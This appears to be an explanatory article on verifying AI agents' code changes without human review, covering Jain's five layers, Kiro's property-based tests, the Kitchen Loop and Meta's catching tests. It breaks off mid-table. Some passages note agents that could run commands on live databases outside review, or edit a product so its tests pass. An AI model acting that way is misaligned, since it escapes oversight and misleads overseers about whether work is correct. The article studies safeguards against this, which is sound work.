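# Verifying AI agents' changes to enterprise systems with automated adversarial testing instead of manual review

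## How changes reach production, and why human review has become the constraint

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Agents now write much of the code that companies run, and some companies also let agents act directly on the systems that serve their customers. For decades, the usual safeguard against bad changes to such systems has been code review, in which a second programmer reads the new code before it takes effect. But agents write code faster than people can read it, so some organisations have started to replace code review with automated checks. They write down what the system must do, precisely enough for a program to test it, and then run software that tries to make each change fail.

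Organisations disagree about how much human review software changes need. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes both extremes. OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement, while guidelines from the open-source project Debian and the security organisation OWASP require a person to review every proposal.

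### The path of a change

A change is any alteration to a production system, the live system that customers use. It may be new code, new configuration or a command that someone runs. Suppose an online shop decides to refund the delivery fee when a customer returns a whole order. Someone describes the task, and a programmer or an agent takes it on. Teams keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, which records each edit so that anyone can undo it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes a routine in which the programmer or agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code where edits don't affect anyone else's work, and groups related edits into commits. When the refund code seems finished, the programmer or agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits held for checks and approval.

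The pull request usually starts a pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys a change. The pipeline runs the project's tests, and a reviewer reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new. The reviewer asks questions and requests corrections. Once the reviewer approves the change, the author merges the branch into the main code. Google made code review compulsory early in its history. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports about 20,000 reviewed changes there on an average workday.

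Merged code still has to reach customers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta typically releases a new version first to a small part of the system (a canary) and then in stages to the rest. Engineers watch logs and other measurements, and roll back to the old version if something looks wrong. A staged rollout limits the blast radius, the amount of damage a faulty change can do. If the refund code has a fault and only one customer in a hundred is on the new version, the shop can stop the rollout before the fault reaches the other ninety-nine.

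Code written by an agent goes through this path like any other author's, but an agent with credentials for the live system can bypass it. Suppose a bug in the refund code has left a few hundred customers with the wrong balance, and a programmer asks an agent to correct the balances. The agent could propose a repair script in a pull request, or it could connect to the production database and run the correcting command itself. If it runs the command directly, nobody sees a diff, no test runs, there is no canary, and the change takes effect at once. Rolling back the code will not restore rows that the command has deleted. Better tests for pull requests would not catch a mistake in such a command, so the shop has to rely on the limits on the agent's credentials, any rule that blocks deletions, any prompt that asks a person to confirm, and its backups.

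### What review has been for

Formal review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described code inspections at IBM, planned meetings in which a group went through the code line by line. Modern review is lighter, with one or two colleagues reading a small diff on screen when they have time.

In the best-known study of what people get out of code review, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most popular motive for review, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Yet only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, while twice as many suggested tidier code. Of the 78, 65 dealt with logical slips, such as a wrong expression in a condition, and five with security. Comment counts are limited evidence of what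 review achieves, because one serious bug matters more than any number of remarks about naming, and because programmers may take more care when they know that a colleague will read their work. But Bacchelli and Bird's explanation for the low share of defect comments is persuasive. Finding defects takes a deeper understanding of the code than any other purpose of review, and reviewers often lack it. In the survey, 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review.

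Review also spreads knowledge. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced it mainly to make programmers write code that other people could understand. Managers at Microsoft also wanted it to prevent anyone from changing the product in secret. Requiring someone other than the author to approve a change gives some protection against a careless or dishonest insider, even when the approver reads the change badly. The approval also attaches a person's name to the change, which some code needs for legal reasons. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) argues for dropping mandatory human review of routine changes but still keeps a named person for regulated code.

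Automated checks address the first of these purposes far more directly than the rest. A test suite could catch every defect without teaching anyone how the refund code works. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations on demand, more reliably than a busy colleague can. That may be true, but it is unclear whether anyone will read them. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that review shouldn't be handed to an agent because it was the main way to find out what was happening in the product. But developers in their survey were split, 43% to 38%, on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code, though 62% said that it now felt less like a chance to mentor someone.

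### Why reading became the slow step

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review kept pace with writing only because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Nobody planned this advantage, and it disappears once an agent writes the code.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s for machines with several processors, gives the size of the effect. If a step takes up a share P of the total time and becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole process is

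S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P / s)

If a team spends 80% of its delivery time writing code and 20% reviewing it, and agents make the writing ten times faster, writing shrinks from 0.80 to 0.08 of the original time while review stays at 0.20. Delivery becomes 1 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 3.6, times faster, and review now takes up 71% of the remaining time. Even if writing took no time at all, delivery would be only 5 times faster than it was originally. Halving the review time instead would make it about 5.6 times faster, which is more than any further improvement in writing could achieve.

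The real figures show the same flattening. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines written by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%. Their model treats AI output and human effort as strong complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog commentary with the same title as the paper, compares the two to the tyres and chassis of a car and notes the similarity to Amdahl's law. However, the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, and review is only one of the human steps between a pull request and a release.

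Amdahl's formula also holds the review time per change fixed, which makes its estimate optimistic because changes have grown. At Meta, the average diff landed by a human author contained 106% more significant lines than a year before, and each developer produced 51% more diffs a month, according to Adams and colleagues. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer to review. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Review also takes up authors' time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure showing that the average change takes about 60 minutes of its author's active attention between being sent for review and being submitted. At that rate, a developer whose agents open five pull requests a day would spend five hours seeing them through.

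Review quality is harder to measure, and the evidence is mostly self-reported. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company (three of the four authors work at Microsoft). Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Asked about reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said these had become more common and 19% said less common. In addition, 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said less often. Reviewers have traditionally dealt with unfamiliar code by asking the person who wrote it, which helps less when that person can't explain it. Most respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. If anything they had slightly more, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely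 to use it.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked similar questions of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026) reported the results in November 2026 in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if review is seen as a bottleneck, but Meta's records and the larger survey by Newman and colleagues also suggest that it is one.

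Despite the 47%, 82% of respondents in the same survey said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But when respondents described that review, 58% said that they understood the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly checked whether the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's blast radius and its effect on the architecture. LeadDev also asked who is responsible for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. So in many companies a person still approves changes, but often without understanding them in detail, and few respondents would hold that person responsible.

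### Jain's five layers

If approval has already become this cursory, one response is to stop requiring it. In March 2026, Ankit Jain's essay *How to Kill the Code Review* proposed that people review specifications (written statements of what the software must do) instead of code. Jain runs Aviator, which sells a platform to engineering teams that use AI. The newsletter Latent Space published the essay with an editor's note expressing reservations. The essay proposes five layers of checks to replace human code reviewers.

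The first is competition, in which three agents attempt the same task in different ways and the team keeps the version that passes the most checks, has the smallest diff, or adds no new outside libraries. The extra versions now cost little to generate, but three copies of one model may well misread a request in the same way.

Deterministic checks come next. They return a pass or fail that an agent cannot dispute. Some apply to the whole organisation, such as a ban on passwords in the code. Others apply to one area, such as a rule that every amount in a payments system must use the data type for money. Jain insists that a team define these checks before the code is written, because an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both.

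People write the third layer, the acceptance criteria, in ordinary language. A tool turns the criteria into tests, and nobody looks at the code unless a test fails. For the refund, a criterion might read, "Given an order of two items, when the customer returns both, then the shop refunds both prices and the delivery fee."

The fourth layer limits permissions. An agent fixing a date-parsing bug can access only the affected file and its tests. Any edit to login rules or database structure goes to a person, however confident the agent's report sounds. This is the only one of the five layers that also restrains an agent running commands on a live system, because the others examine code that has not yet taken effect.

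The last is adversarial verification, in which one agent writes the code and another, which cannot edit it, checks the result against tests the writer has never seen. A third agent can try to break the code. This is in tension with an earlier part of the essay, where Jain dismisses AI code review because a second agent has the same blind spots as the first. The best defence is that an attacker runs the code and reports a failure anyone can reproduce, whereas a reviewer gives an opinion. Still, an attacker with the same blind spots may never try the input that would expose a fault.

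The essay relies on the Swiss-cheese model from accident research, in which each layer has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. The argument therefore depends on the layers failing independently. Two checks that each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same faults. Jain gives no measurements of how often the layers fail together.

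### The oracle problem

Nearly every layer of checking can miss the same fault if nobody has defined the correct behavior. A check needs a standard of correctness, and software testers call the source of that standard an oracle. It may be a test, a rule, a model or a person. The oracle problem is that a check can be no better than its oracle. For example, the refund criterion covers a customer who returns both items. If the customer sends them back in separate parcels, the code might refund the delivery fee twice, yet all three competing versions would still pass the acceptance test. An attacking agent may well try two parcels and observe two refunds, but unless someone has decided what the shop owes in that case, the agent can only guess whether the second refund is a fault or intended.

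Developers told Newman and colleagues of pull requests that passed their tests but did damage elsewhere in the product. In one case, an AI-written change fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way people view their mail "like 99% of the time". Neither tests nor review caught this, and the team noticed only after merging the code.

A good reviewer is also an oracle, though much of the standard they apply is in their head. Nobody at the shop has written down that a delivery fee should be refunded only once, but a colleague who knows the business might immediately object to a second refund. Replacing that colleague requires writing such expectations down, and one reader replied to Jain's essay that its supporters are naive about how much harder a full specification is to write than the code itself. In a later talk, also titled *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain (2026) suggested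 building the standard gradually by recording the decisions behind the code and turning any objection that reviewers keep making into an automatic check. This is a sensible way to collect unwritten rules, but it works only while somebody still reads enough code to object.

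## Turning written requirements into tests: Kiro and the Kitchen Loop

In spec-driven development, a person and an agent try to settle what counts as correct before any code exists. They write a specification together, and the agent then builds the software from it. Many teams already keep design documents, but Brandt, in *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, reserves the term for teams that treat the specification as the authority and change the code when the two conflict.

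The idea is about fifty years old, but most projects never adopted it because specifications took a lot of work to write and soon went out of date. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents may change this, because an agent can work from ordinary prose and draft a specification in minutes. They found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, although one automated account created 13,749 of those repositories. Nearly all of the files were first added in 2025 or later.

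### From a sentence to a test

Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, organises work around specifications. According to Kiro's *Concepts*, each specification consists of three files: requirements, a technical design and an implementation plan. The agent drafts them in that order from the user's description of a feature, and the user can correct them before the agent writes any code.

The requirements follow EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a small set of fixed sentence patterns. Requirements about normal events use WHEN, as in "WHEN a customer returns every item in an order, THE shop SHALL refund the delivery fee." Requirements about errors use IF and THEN, and requirements that hold during some state use WHILE. The patterns encourage the writer to name a trigger and an observable response. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives "The system shall authenticate users"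 as an example of an untestable requirement, because it names no output. A testable version would state that valid credentials return a session token.

During the design phase, Kiro picks out the requirements it can test and turns them into properties. A property is a rule that must hold for every input of a certain kind. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* gives the example of a traffic-light simulator whose requirements forbid two green lights at once. The property is that after any sequence of operations, at most one direction is green. Kiro then writes a property-based test, which expresses the rule in code and tries many generated inputs to look for a violation. The technique goes back to QuickCheck, a tool released in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. Kiro's tests use later tools of the same kind, such as Hypothesis for Python and fast-check for TypeScript. Amazon added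 the feature when Kiro became generally available on 17 November 2025, according to Mamezou Developer Site's *Getting Started with Property-Based Testing in Kiro* (2025).

When the test runs, a generator produces random inputs, 100 by default, and the test checks the rule on each. If an input breaks the rule, the testing tool shrinks it by removing elements and reducing numbers step by step, keeping each change that still makes the test fail, until it reaches a very small failing input. Kiro uses that input to repair the code. If the fault might be in the specification or the test instead, Kiro prompts the developer to choose which of the three to change.

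The tests Kiro writes for Python run under pytest, the language's standard testing tool, so a pipeline can repeat them on every later change. But Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes them as optional by default, and as of August 2026 only the desktop editor supported them. A company that wants to require them for merging has to enforce that itself.

### Two refunds of 60 on a payment of 100

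Suppose the online shop requires that refunds on a payment never exceed the amount paid. In EARS this becomes "IF a refund would take the total refunded above the amount paid, THEN THE payment system SHALL reject it." The property is that for any payment P and any sequence of refund requests, the accepted refunds satisfy

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ P

after every request.

Suppose the agent's code compares each refund request only with the original payment, so it enforces only that each rᵢ ≤ P. One ordinary unit test might check that the system accepts a refund of 60 on a payment of 100, and another that it rejects a refund of 120. Both pass, because the two rules are identical for a single refund. The property-based test generates sequences of refunds, including one with two refunds of 60. The code accepts both because each is less than 100, but they total 120, so the test fails. Correct code would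 reject the second refund because only 40 of the payment remains.

The first failure in a real run would probably be messier, perhaps a payment of 8,417 with refunds of 12, 7,903 and 5,266. Shrinking would reduce it to a payment of 1 and two refunds of 1, which makes it obvious that the fault involves repeated refunds and doesn't depend on the size of the amounts.

The test's chance of finding the fault depends on the generator. If each trial exposes a fault with probability p, then n independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Two random refunds between zero and the payment add up to more than the payment about half the time, so 100 trials are almost certain to expose this fault. If only one sequence in a thousand triggered it, 100 trials would miss it about 90% of the time. A generator that produced only single refunds would never expose it. The test also wouldn't expose a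 fault that depends on timing. If two requests arrive at the same moment, each may read the remaining balance before the other updates it, and the corrected code could still pay out twice.

The property is also weak because code that rejects every refund satisfies it. The shop needs a second property requiring the system to accept any refund within the remaining amount.

Still, a general rule can catch cases that nobody listed. For example, a customer might return both items from an order in separate parcels. If the items cost 45 each and delivery cost 10, code that treats each parcel as a complete return will refund 55 twice. The total of 110 exceeds the 100 the customer paid, so the property fails. But if the order has three items at 30 each and the customer returns two of them separately, the same code refunds 40 twice. The total is only 80, so the test passes, even though the customer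 kept an item and the shop did not owe a delivery refund.

### How many faults agents find this way

In *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, Dakwala describes a fault that Kiro found in its own code. The agent had written code to store access keys under each provider's name, and the test checked that a key saved under any name comes back unchanged. On the 75th trial, the generator tried the name "__proto__", which JavaScript reserves for an object's link to its parent, and the key did not come back. An attacker could not have exploited the fault as the code stood, but a later edit might have made it dangerous. The developers of the fast-check testing library had included this string in their generator because it was known to cause problems, so the discovery was not just luck. The test drew on their experience, which is one answer to the worry that an agent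 testing its own code will overlook the same problems it missed when writing it.

One success doesn't show how many faults go unnoticed. To measure that, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries without making the libraries' existing tests fail. Agents told to write property-based tests from the documentation found 42% to 83% of the bugs, depending on the model. The researchers chose only bugs that such tests can reach. They note that this excludes many real bugs, such as those that depend on the state of a database or the order of network messages. Enterprise systems rely heavily on databases and network messages.

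*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports 65 new bugs, all confirmed by maintainers, in ten real programs that included compilers and databases. Most of the reported bugs were wrong results, which don't crash the program, so only a stated rule can expose them. MetaMut, a mature tool that feeds compilers generated programs to make them crash, found 23 compiler crashes while the agent found four, and the two sets did not overlap. Property-based tests therefore complement crash-finding tools but can't replace them.

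All these results depend on someone having written down the relevant rule. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on 90 past production bugs at Google. An agent read the corrected code without knowing what the bug had been, wrote a specification of each function, and then wrote ordinary tests from it. The researchers ran those tests on the faulty version. The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when the specification contained the rule that the bug violated, and in 19.4% when it didn't. Part of this gap may arise because bugs that are easy to describe are also easy to test for.

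A better comparison is with an agent that wrote tests directly. Over five attempts, writing a specification first raised the share of bugs caught from 53% to 63% but used 38% more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. In about two-thirds of the analysed misses where the specification already contained the relevant rule, the agent still chose inputs that were too simple or skipped scenarios that the specification described. The experiment favoured this method because the agent worked from corrected code. An agent that infers its rules from buggy code may write the bug into the specification.

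### The Kitchen Loop

Kiro starts only when a person requests a feature, whereas the system described in *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) works through a product's whole specification on its own, testing and repairing as it goes. Roy ran it on two products from the company Almanak: a toolkit for writing trading programs that run on blockchains, and a service that looks for market signals.

The specification is a grid. Each cell is a claim that a feature works on a given platform for a given action, for example that users can borrow through the lending service Aave on the Ethereum blockchain. The toolkit covers 14 blockchains, more than 30 outside services and 21 kinds of action. An empty cell marks an untested claim, so the grid shows how much of the product remains unchecked.

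An agent picks a scenario and attempts it as a customer would. For the toolkit, it writes a small trading program, runs it and records what breaks. Around 30% of the scenarios test a single feature, and 50% combine several, which exposes most of the new bugs. The remaining 20% cover things the product can't yet do and produce a list of what is missing. The system then files a ticket for each failure, writes a fix and opens a pull request. Models from several companies review the pull request, and the system merges it without waiting for a person. Each round ends with regression tests, which check that the product still works as well as before.

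Roy calls a test "unbeatable" if the person who wrote the code cannot fake its result. For the toolkit, such a test checks that an action compiles, that it runs on a copy of the real blockchain, that the software reads the output correctly, and that account balances have changed by exactly the expected amount. The last check matters most. For a refund, the equivalent would be checking the customer's balance instead of trusting a message that the refund succeeded.

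Unit tests alone had not been enough. In one case, an agent built a service for trying out trading strategies on past data, and all 38 of its unit tests passed. But nobody had started the service and sent it a request, which would have shown that it accepted a job and then immediately failed because the agent had never connected the data sources. Roy's remedy is a test card, on which the agent that built the feature writes the exact commands a user would run and the exact output they should produce, including at least one case of bad input. A second agent, which sees only the card, carries out the steps. It runs on the weakest available model, because a stronger one might work around vague instructions and hide the problem. A script then checks that the second agent has not edited the product to make the test pass.

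"Unbeatable" overstates what the card can do. The agent that wrote the code also decides what the card tests, so if the agent has misunderstood the feature, the card will contain the same mistake. A holdout scenario, which the coding agent never sees, gives better protection if someone else writes it.

In about seven weeks and 285 rounds, the loop merged 1,094 pull requests. Roy reports zero regressions, meaning that the regression tests detected none in the merged code. That count leaves out failures that users would call regressions. By Roy's own account, models resolving conflicts between overlapping edits sometimes silently undid earlier work, and a person had to notice and revert the merge. For about twenty rounds, a missing access key also meant that the toolkit's demonstration programs were not really testing anything. Those rounds include all 16 consecutive rounds without new bugs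 that Roy presents as a sign of maturity. The loop may not have missed any bugs in that time, but the evidence that there were none is weaker. By the end, the loop had filled only about half of a grid of 1,800 combinations.

The reported cost of about $0.38 per merged pull request covers subscriptions and computing but no human time. Roy estimates supervision at 30 to 60 minutes a week when the loop runs smoothly. At the paper's figure of $15,000 a month for an engineer, this supervision would roughly double the cost, but the total would still be very small. The larger omission is the work of building the grid and the regression tests for each new product.

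Roy advises against the method where no reliable oracle exists, where success is a matter of taste, where nobody can list the product's features, or where failures are irreversible and outside verification is weak. Many older enterprise systems have no such list of features, since their rules exist only in the code and in people's heads. The loop itself also never handled real money, and blockchains suit the method unusually well because anyone can copy one and read every balance on it.

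### Whether a specification is cheaper than the code

*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) calls it a misconception that specifications are simpler than the code they describe, an objection that applies to both Kiro and the Kitchen Loop. If a specification settles every behaviour, whoever writes it must make every decision a programmer would have made, so the work only moves from the code to the specification.

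The argument is sound for complete specifications, but the refund property shows that a partial one can take much less work to write. The property is one line long, while the code it constrains may run to hundreds of lines, with database queries, error messages and calls to a payment provider. It can be short because it rules out a bad outcome without specifying how the code avoids it. But it still allows other bad outcomes, such as the rejection of every refund. Each added property rules out more of them but brings the specification closer to the program in length.

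Many specifications are closer to code than their advocates recommend. Agarwal and colleagues used a model to assess 1,000 documents from 266 active repositories and estimated that 78% of specifications contained implementation detail. Most of those named particular classes, functions, files or library versions. These can change while the intended behaviour stays the same, so the specification goes stale sooner. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications took about twice as long as prompting the agent directly and used two to three times as many tokens, and that it couldn't prove any improvement in the code. That is a single anecdote, and most of the 21 practitioners the researchers interviewed found agents more reliable with specifications. But they couldn't separate this benefit from the improvement in the models over the same period. Brandt, who favours the approach,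 also considers lower total costs unproven at scale.

A 2026 essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly answers this by adding the work of writing and checking the specification to the work of reviewing and correcting what the agent builds. Without a specification, the first part is zero, but someone has to act as the oracle, repeatedly judging the output and asking for changes. A full formal specification removes much of this work but takes very long to write. The total is therefore lowest somewhere in between, at the point where another hour on the specification would save just under an hour of review and rework. The best amount of specification is higher for predictable work, such as data transformations, and for systems in which one agent's output becomes another's input, and lower for exploratory work.

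The essay's curve isn't based on measurements, so a team can't use it to find the minimum. It still answers the objection, which assumes that a specification must be complete to be worth writing. A team could sensibly start with short rules that would cause serious losses if broken, such as the cap on refunds. The essay also recommends deleting detailed build plans once the code and tests exist, because an agent that reads an old plan beside newer code may try to follow both.

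### When the specification itself is wrong

So far the refund cap has been the standard for judging the code, but the cap could itself be wrong. Suppose the shop promises to reimburse return postage on faulty goods. A customer who paid 100 and spent 5 on postage is owed 105. Because the requirement limits refunds to 100, the code rejects the last 5 and passes every test, while code that correctly paid 105 would fail.

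The code that accepted two refunds of 60 violated the specification. A program can find such errors by comparing the code's behaviour with the written rule. The refund cap is an error in the specification itself, because the written rule differs from what the shop wants. No test derived from the specification can find this error, however many inputs it covers, because the written rule is the test's standard for correct behaviour. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) notes that errors in a specification also carry over into every implementation that agents generate from it.

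Kiro's optional analysis offers another way to find some errors in a specification. A model translates each requirement into formal logic several times. If the translations differ in meaning, the wording is probably ambiguous, and Kiro asks the user which reading they intended. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true, then looks for contradictions and gaps. In one example, a customer cancels an order, receives a refund and submits the order again. Two rules that look reasonable separately now conflict, because one requires the shop to fulfil any submitted order that is in stock and the other forbids it to fulfil an order in a cancelled and refunded state.

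The solver could report that the postage promise conflicts with the refund cap only if the shop's specification included the promise. Kiro acknowledges this limit. It states that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user" and identifies unwritten knowledge of this kind as the main weakness of the analysis.

The remaining safeguard is a person who reads the specification, but most of the tool users whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can reach all three. The researchers recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, even if agents produce the rest. For the shop, that would mean asking someone who knows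 about the postage promise to read one sentence about refunds. Most interviewees who set or checked such criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem, but the study can't show that these practices prevented any defects.

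## Tests written to make a change fail: Meta's catching tests

Most production code has no written specification to test against, but it nearly always has a previous version. If a test passes on the old code and fails on the new code, the change altered some behaviour, and someone can ask whether that was intended. Since September 2025, Meta has used language models to write such tests for its riskiest changes.

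### Hardening tests and catching tests

Suppose the online shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 or more. A programmer might write a test that places an order of 80 and checks that delivery is free. The test passes, joins the project's test suite and runs on every later change, so it will fail if somebody breaks free delivery next year. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta call this a hardening test in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025). Most tools that generate tests produce hardening tests, because they can treat whatever the code does now as correct and so don't need a specification.

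A tool that keeps only passing tests cannot report a bug in the change it is testing, and it may record the bug as correct behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests from three Python projects, using only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write tests for each faulty version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so fixing the fault would break them. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault, and a tool that keeps only passing tests would have discarded those. After several more changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that had enforced a fault still did so. The faults were artificial, and the researchers assumed that developers accept every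 generated test without checking it, though that assumption fits a team that has stopped reading code.

A catching test is one that fails on the change under test, so it can't join the test suite alongside that change. Either the change has a bug that someone needs to fix, or the test is mistaken and someone discards it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "weak catch" for any test that passes on the old code and fails on the new, and "strong catch" for one whose failure reveals a real bug.

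Fuzzing, an older technique, also looks for faults in the code as it stands. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. Google (2014) described two years of fuzzing FFmpeg, an audio and video library that its Chrome browser uses. Its engineers automatically altered sample media files, at first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000. Fuzzing doesn't need a specification because no program should crash. Without one, though, it finds only crashes and similarly obvious faults, whereas a property-based test checks a stated rule on each generated input. A fuzzer would report nothing if the shop started charging for delivery on an order of exactly 50, because the program wouldn't crash.

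### Mutation testing and the limits of coverage

Before relying on tests, a team needs to know whether they could detect a fault at all. The most common measure is line coverage, the percentage of lines of code that run during the tests. The shop's delivery rule might look like this:

```
if total >= 50:
    fee = 0
else:
    fee = 5
```

Suppose delivery is free for orders of 50 or more. One test with an order of 80 and another with an order of 20 together run every line, so coverage is 100%. If a programmer types `>` instead of `>=`, an order of exactly 50 is charged for delivery, but both tests still pass. A test can also run a line without checking the result. Harman and colleagues give the extreme case of a test whose only check is always true, which can raise coverage but never reveal a bug.

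Mutation testing measures the power to detect faults more directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as `>=` changed to `>`. These copies are called mutants. The tool runs the test suite on each mutant, and if any test fails, the suite has "killed" it. A mutant that survives is an example of a fault that the suite would miss. The mutation score is

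score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant has different code but behaves exactly like the original. If all prices are whole numbers, for example, `total > 49` does the same as `total >= 50`, so no test can tell them apart. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, which is one reason mutation testing has been awkward to use. The shop's `>` mutant survives the two original tests, but a third test, with an order of exactly 50, kills it while coverage stays at 100%.

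Coverage is a particularly poor measure of how good model-written tests are. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), coverage was close to 100% for most test suites while mutation scores varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11. The correlation is low partly because coverage hardly varied, which also means coverage could not distinguish strong suites from weak ones. Suites with more checks had somewhat lower mutation scores.

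Meta built a system called ACH that uses a language model to plant a few realistic faults of a particular kind in a program, whereas conventional mutation tools apply fixed rules throughout it. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes using ACH to protect against privacy bugs. ACH gave the model an example of a past privacy bug, and the model introduced a similar one into existing code. If the existing tests missed the planted bug, the model wrote a new test that passed on the original code and failed on the version with the bug.

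From 10,795 classes (self-contained units of code), ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of these were identical to the original code, and some others only added a comment saying there was a bug. After filtering out mutants that seemed equivalent to the original code, ACH generated 571 tests. Engineers reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 73%, although they judged only about 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) covered no new lines, so a tool that selected tests by coverage would have discarded them, yet each caught a planted fault that no existing test had caught.

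*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of programming exercises, higher than an older test generator or plain prompting achieved. However, the researchers told the model which mutants had survived, so its tests were improved using the same measure that was then used to judge them. A high mutation score is good evidence that tests check something, but weaker evidence that they will catch the mistakes programmers and agents actually make.

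### How Meta tests a change

Meta's catching tests use mutants to help a model write a test aimed at one change, rather than to measure an existing test suite. The process is too resource-intensive to run on every change, so a model trained on earlier changes selects the new changes most likely to cause a severe failure. The tests then run overnight on spare computers.

Suppose an agent adds a gift-wrapping option to the shop and rewrites the delivery calculation along the way. A language model reads the code and the title and summary of the change, and infers that the author wanted to let customers pay for wrapping without changing the price of orders that don't include it. The model then lists ways an attempt to do this could go wrong, such as shifting the threshold for free delivery.

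For each risk, the model makes a mutant of the old code that contains the mistake, such as `>` in place of `>=`. It then writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. In this example, the test places an order of exactly 50 without wrapping and checks that delivery is free. The system then runs the test on the agent's new code. If the test fails there, it is a candidate catch.

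The test can also catch mistakes that differ from the planted one. For example, it would fail if the agent had raised the threshold to 60. Becker and colleagues rely on a long-standing finding from mutation testing research that tests able to detect small artificial faults tend to detect many real ones too.

Meta also runs a simpler version, nicknamed "dodgy diff", which doesn't infer intent. It treats the new code as a mutant of the old code and has the model write a test that distinguishes the two.

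Because every test must pass on the old code, both versions of the method can find only damage to existing behaviour. If the agent adds gift wrapping and charges the wrong price for it, the old code has no wrapping price to compare with, so the shop still needs a written requirement.

Most candidate catches are false alarms, so automated filters give each one a score from −1 (almost certainly false) to 1 (almost certainly a bug). Some filters are rules that Meta's engineers derived from examining 600 candidates by hand. A candidate gets a low score if the test failed because of a faulty stand-in for another component, or because it required an ordering that doesn't matter. It gets a high score if a value changed from true to false although nobody had edited the code that defines it, or if any behaviour changed when the author had only meant to tidy the code. Other filters use language models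 from several companies to assess whether each failure looks unintended.

A member of Meta's team reviews the remaining candidates and decides whether to contact the engineer responsible for the change. The engineer gets a short message about behaviour, with no test code. In the shop's case it might be, "An order of exactly 50 used to get free delivery and is now charged 5. Is that expected?" Engineers told the team that they could dismiss a false alarm within a few minutes.

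### What the tests caught

Becker and colleagues compared the two change-specific methods with several ways of reusing hardening tests:

| How the model wrote the tests | Tests | Candidate catches | Tests per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | 448 |
| Hardening tests with no further requirement | 4,499 | 89 | 51 |
| Hardening tests that had to add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 103 |
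| Hardening tests that had to kill a mutant | 754 | 6 | 126 |
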